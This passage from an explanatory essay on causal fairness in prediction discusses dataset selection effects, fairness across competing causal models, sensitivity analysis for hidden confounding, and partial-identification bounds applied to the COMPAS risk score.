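Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, groups variables into clusters, because a graph of clusters is much easier to estimate. The paper also uses a weaker goal than counterfactual fairness, called interventional fairness. It roughly requires predictions to have the same distribution over the population whichever group everyone was assigned to. A perfect experiment could test this requirement. For that reason, the requirement can't distinguish the two coin models, and the prediction X satisfies it in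 both.

### Who is in the data

The people in a dataset are rarely a random sample of the population, and this can make a causal model wrong even if its arrows are right. In the earlier mathematics example, applying depended on both sex and ability, so explaining away made the two correlated among the applicants, although they weren't correlated in the population.

Fawkes and colleagues show that even if background factors are independent of sex in the whole population, the usual assumption that they are also independent within a dataset holds only under one of three conditions:

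1. The dataset includes everyone, as a census does.
2. Selection doesn't depend on the covariates, or on sex as well as the covariates, in a way that links them, as when researchers sample people at random.
3. Selection depends on both, but being of the other sex would have multiplied everyone's chance of inclusion by the same factor.

The third condition would hold only by coincidence. In law school applications, for example, there is no reason to expect that men and women of every ability would be deterred in exactly the same proportion.

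In some datasets a short calculation can show that the assumption fails. The census income data from 1994 are 33% women and 67% men, while the US population was 50.9% women and 49.1% men. Women were therefore less likely to be in the data than men by a factor of

$$\frac{0.33 \times 0.491}{0.67 \times 0.509} \approx 0.475.$$

Under the third condition, this factor would apply to every woman, so no woman's chance of inclusion could be above 47.5%, even if she would have been certain to be included as a man. But the data's compilers used fixed rules, such as requiring people to work more than zero hours and earn more than $100 a year. Any woman in the census who met the rules was certain to be included, so the condition must be false.

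For the law school survey, the same calculation gives a limit of about 79%, and for a set of German loan applications about 42%. Nobody knows whether any woman's chance of being in either dataset was above its limit, so the test is inconclusive for both. Passing the test is no evidence that the assumption holds. Fawkes and colleagues think the assumption probably fails for the law school survey too, because applying depends on grades and test scores.

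If the assumption fails, a predictor built to be counterfactually fair under it is guaranteed only to satisfy demographic parity among the people in the data. The failure also affects path-specific methods, including those that Nabi and Shpitser and, separately, Chiappa tested on the census income data. For that dataset, the usual results no longer guarantee that the data determine the effects along each path.

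### Satisfying several models at once

If a modeler can't choose between causal models and requires a predictor to be exactly fair under all of them, there is usually no useful predictor left. In the coin example, to be fair under the first model, the hospital must give the same prediction to people with the same X in both groups. To be fair under the second, it must give the same prediction to someone in group 0 with X = 1 and someone in group 1 with X = 0. To meet both requirements, it must give everyone the same prediction.

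Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, therefore relax the criterion. When a person's group changes, their prediction must change by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The researchers train a predictor for accuracy while penalizing violations of this condition under each of several causal models.

In the red car example, the redness of a car is X = A + U, and the accident score is Y = U. Suppose a rival explanation is that group 1 drivers live in a region where dealers sell redder cars, and that changing a driver's group would change neither the region nor the car. If the prediction is *s*X + *t*A plus a constant, moving a driver to group 1 changes it by *s* + *t* under the original model and by *t* under the rival. The prediction is exactly fair under both only if *s* and *t* are zero.

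If ε is 0.1, the insurer can use 0.2X − 0.1A. This prediction rises by 0.1 under the original model and falls by 0.1 under the rival. Its mean squared error is about 0.64. A constant prediction has an error of 1, and X − A, which is exactly fair if the original model is right, has an error of 0. The insurer therefore gives up most of its accuracy to guard against the rival explanation.

Russell and colleagues tested the method on the law school survey and the COMPAS data, using two causal models for each. The law school models came from the original counterfactual fairness paper. Lowering ε made the law school predictions less accurate. On the COMPAS data, the classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction when ε was small, and they approached the unconstrained classifier's accuracy as ε grew.

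They considered assigning a probability to each causal model and averaging, but decided against it because the averaged prediction could be unfair under every model on the list, and a regulator may want to know the worst case. Their method still protects against unfairness only under the models on the list.

### A budget for hidden confounding

Listing models is impractical when there may be a hidden common cause of unknown strength. Researchers can instead use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong the hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion, and experts can then judge whether that is plausible. The approach goes back to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on whether smoking causes lung cancer.

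Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, adapt it to counterfactual fairness. In their law school example, race affects college grades and LSAT scores, and college grades affect LSAT scores. Each score also has an error term, which stands for everything else that influences it. They first build a predictor from the error terms, assuming that these are uncorrelated. A hidden common cause such as tutoring would make them correlated, so they set a confounding budget, which is the largest correlation they will consider. They then calculate how unfair the predictor could be:

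1. Fit a second version of the causal model to the same data, with the correlation between the error terms fixed at the limit of the budget.
2. Compute each student's error terms under this version.
3. Change the student's race, keep those error terms, and recompute the college grades and LSAT score.
4. Put the recomputed scores into the *original* model to get the error terms that it would have estimated.
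5. Square the difference between the predictions for the actual and the recomputed student, and average over all students.

If the original model is right, the result is zero. The analyst can't simply estimate the correlation, because the data generally don't determine it.

The tutoring example shows that a wrong model doesn't always make a predictor unfair. The original model's error term for the LSAT is LSAT − 0.5 × grades + 0.5A. Moving a student to group 1 lowers both scores by a point, so this term changes by −1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Counterfactual fairness depends on the total effect of group membership, which the model gets right even though it is wrong about the path through college grades. The same holds for any linear version of the law school model. Kilbertus and colleagues' equations can be nonlinear, and their fitting method shrinks the coefficients, so their measure can be above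 zero.

For the law school survey, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, stayed fairly level between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations raised unfairness less than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the early jump comes from a small misspecification of the model and the final rise from numerical instability.

Their other dataset was a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. They predicted overall health from satisfaction with the job, with managers and with the organization, and race was the protected attribute. With three error terms, the worst case doesn't always occur when every correlation is at its limit, so they used an optimization algorithm to search for it. The pattern was similar, with an early rise, a plateau and a small increase at the end.

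In both studies, they report that the fair predictor remained less unfair at every level of confounding than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that didn't. But they measured unfairness differently for the two kinds of predictor. For the fair predictor, they measured how much a student's or worker's prediction would change if their race were different. For the ordinary predictors, they measured the average squared distance between their predictions for actual people and the fair predictor's, which involves no change of race.

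In the red car example, the prediction 0.8(X − 0.5) differs from the fair prediction U by 0.2 on this second measure, but it changes by 0.8 (0.64 when squared) when a driver's group changes. A prediction that was the same for everybody would be perfectly fair, yet its distance from U would be 1. The comparison is therefore not evidence that the fair predictor holds up better than the ordinary ones.

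The budget also covers only hidden causes that two covariates share, not hidden links between the covariates and group membership, which selection creates. For example, the usual model's mistake about the women who applied to study mathematics doesn't depend on any correlation between the covariates.

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow for hidden causes that group membership shares with the outcome, the mediators, or the other recorded variables. In their example, a model predicts prison sentences from the offense and criminal history, while housing, family background and birthplace are not recorded. With two groups, any value of the hidden cause can be at most Γ times as common in one group as in the other, where Γ is their sensitivity parameter. If Γ is 1, there is no confounding.

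Suppose judges imprison 30% of defendants in group 0 and 50% in group 1, and we ignore all other variables. With no confounding, being in group 1 would raise the imprisonment rate of group 0's defendants by 20 points. If Γ is 2, a hidden cause could have left one group with more of the defendants who would be imprisoned. The rate for group 0's defendants, had they belonged to group 1, could then be anywhere from 25% to 75%, so the effect lies between −5 and 45 points. An effect of zero becomes possible once Γ reaches about 1.67. The judges' critics and defenders could then argue about whether any hidden cause is that unevenly distributed.

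Schröder and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. They also train predictors to keep the worst case within a limit and test them on artificial data and on real data about prison sentences.

Flaws in the data can also distort statistical measures of group differences. Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, tested common measures using three kinds of classifier on 14 datasets, and found that even minor flaws could change the results. Suppose a court's records show that 100 people were rearrested in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, and that a risk score failed to flag 25 of those people in each group. The recorded false negative rate is 25% in both groups. If police failed to catch another 25 people in group 0 who reoffended, and the score had flagged none of them, that group's true rate is 50/125 = 40%, and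 errors in 2.5% of its records have hidden a 15-point gap between the groups.

### Bounds for the COMPAS score

Sensitivity analysis requires someone to specify how strong the hidden cause is. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, instead use partial identification. They look for the range of values that fit the data, without assuming any limit on how strong the confounding is.

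Their method runs FCI to find the graphs that fit the data, then drops those that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining graph, it samples many complete causal models that reproduce the data, computes the effect of interest in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Hidden variables could in principle take any values, which would make this search endless, but Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of states is enough. Four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes have 16 possible combinations, and a hidden variable with 17 states can match both the data and the effect. In a simulation with 50,000 cases, the intervals contained the true values.

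The 95% range is narrower than the full range of possibilities. In the coin example, the share of people whose X would change could be anything from 0% to 100%, so a 95% range that omits the most extreme results could exclude both original models. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

They applied the method to ProPublica's COMPAS data and reduced each variable to two values. Defendants were Black or not, over 30 or not, and male or female, and scores above 5 counted as high. They also used the number of prior charges and whether the current charge was a felony. They compared the share of high scores between the two groups defined by each protected attribute.

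| Comparison | Difference in share with a high score | Interval for the spurious effect |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants and others | 25.4 points | 23.5 to 27.7 points |
| Over 30 and under 30 | −20.2 points | −26.1 to 31.6 points |
| Men and women | 6.3 points | −12.8 to 15.2 points |

The interval for age is too wide to show whether the spurious effect raises or lowers older defendants' scores. (The paper's text gives a width of about 42 points, but the endpoints in its table are 58 points apart.) Some other results show the direction of the effect but not its size. If the score had treated defendants over 30 as under 30, with everything else about them unchanged, their chance of a high score would have been between 3 and 45 points higher. A woman with a misdemeanor charge and at most two prior charges would have been between 8 and 47 points more likely to get a high score if she had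 been a man.

The interval for race is narrow because FCI and the background assumptions produced a graph in which race has no causal path to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by construction, and the spurious effect must equal the whole observed difference of 25.4 points. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in estimating that difference from the data.

Rho and colleagues describe the result as how much more likely a person would have been to get a high score if they had been Black. In their graph, however, race has no effect on a person's circumstances or score. The 25-point gap is between different people, whose circumstances differ for reasons the graph does not specify.

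### What the verdict on race is worth

In this graph, race has no causal path to the COMPAS score, so the score passes Kusner and colleagues' test of counterfactual fairness with respect to race. That result depends entirely on the arrows missing from the graph. If race affects how police treat people, and so how many prior charges they have, the score could pass only if race's effects on it happened to cancel out.

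Other causal models of the same data include those arrows. In both of Russell and colleagues' models, race affects juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the score. In an earlier graph by Zhang and Bareinboim, two of the new study's three researchers, race affects prior convictions. The result of running a discovery algorithm on six yes-or-no variables is weak evidence against unequal policing, a well-documented possibility. The data also include only people the police had arrested, so selection may have distorted the correlations the algorithm used.

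Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another algorithm or another coding of the variables could produce a different graph. They note, for instance, that comparing Hispanic defendants with everyone else would have given entirely different results. They also don't take the finding to mean that the score is fair, because they think a spurious path can be unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's output. If the hidden common cause is a defendant's zip code, a developer's model could infer the zip code and use it against Black defendants, even though race didn't cause anyone to live there.

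This is a reasonable position, but it means that passing the test is weak evidence. The test assumes that race doesn't affect criminal records and that neighborhood isn't part of what race is, and the people who most doubt the verdict reject one or the other of these assumptions. The 25-point difference in high scores is much better established than any explanation for it.

Zanna and colleagues suggest that auditors attach a "causal card" to each claim about fairness. The card would list the causal graphs the auditor considered, what the data leave out, and whether the finding is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. A card for COMPAS would record that one analysis found no path from race, that other published graphs include one, and that the question is unresolved. Nobody has tested whether officials would read such cards or act on them. Zanna and colleagues also warn that institutions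 may play down uncertainty to get a system approved and emphasize it to delay fixing one.
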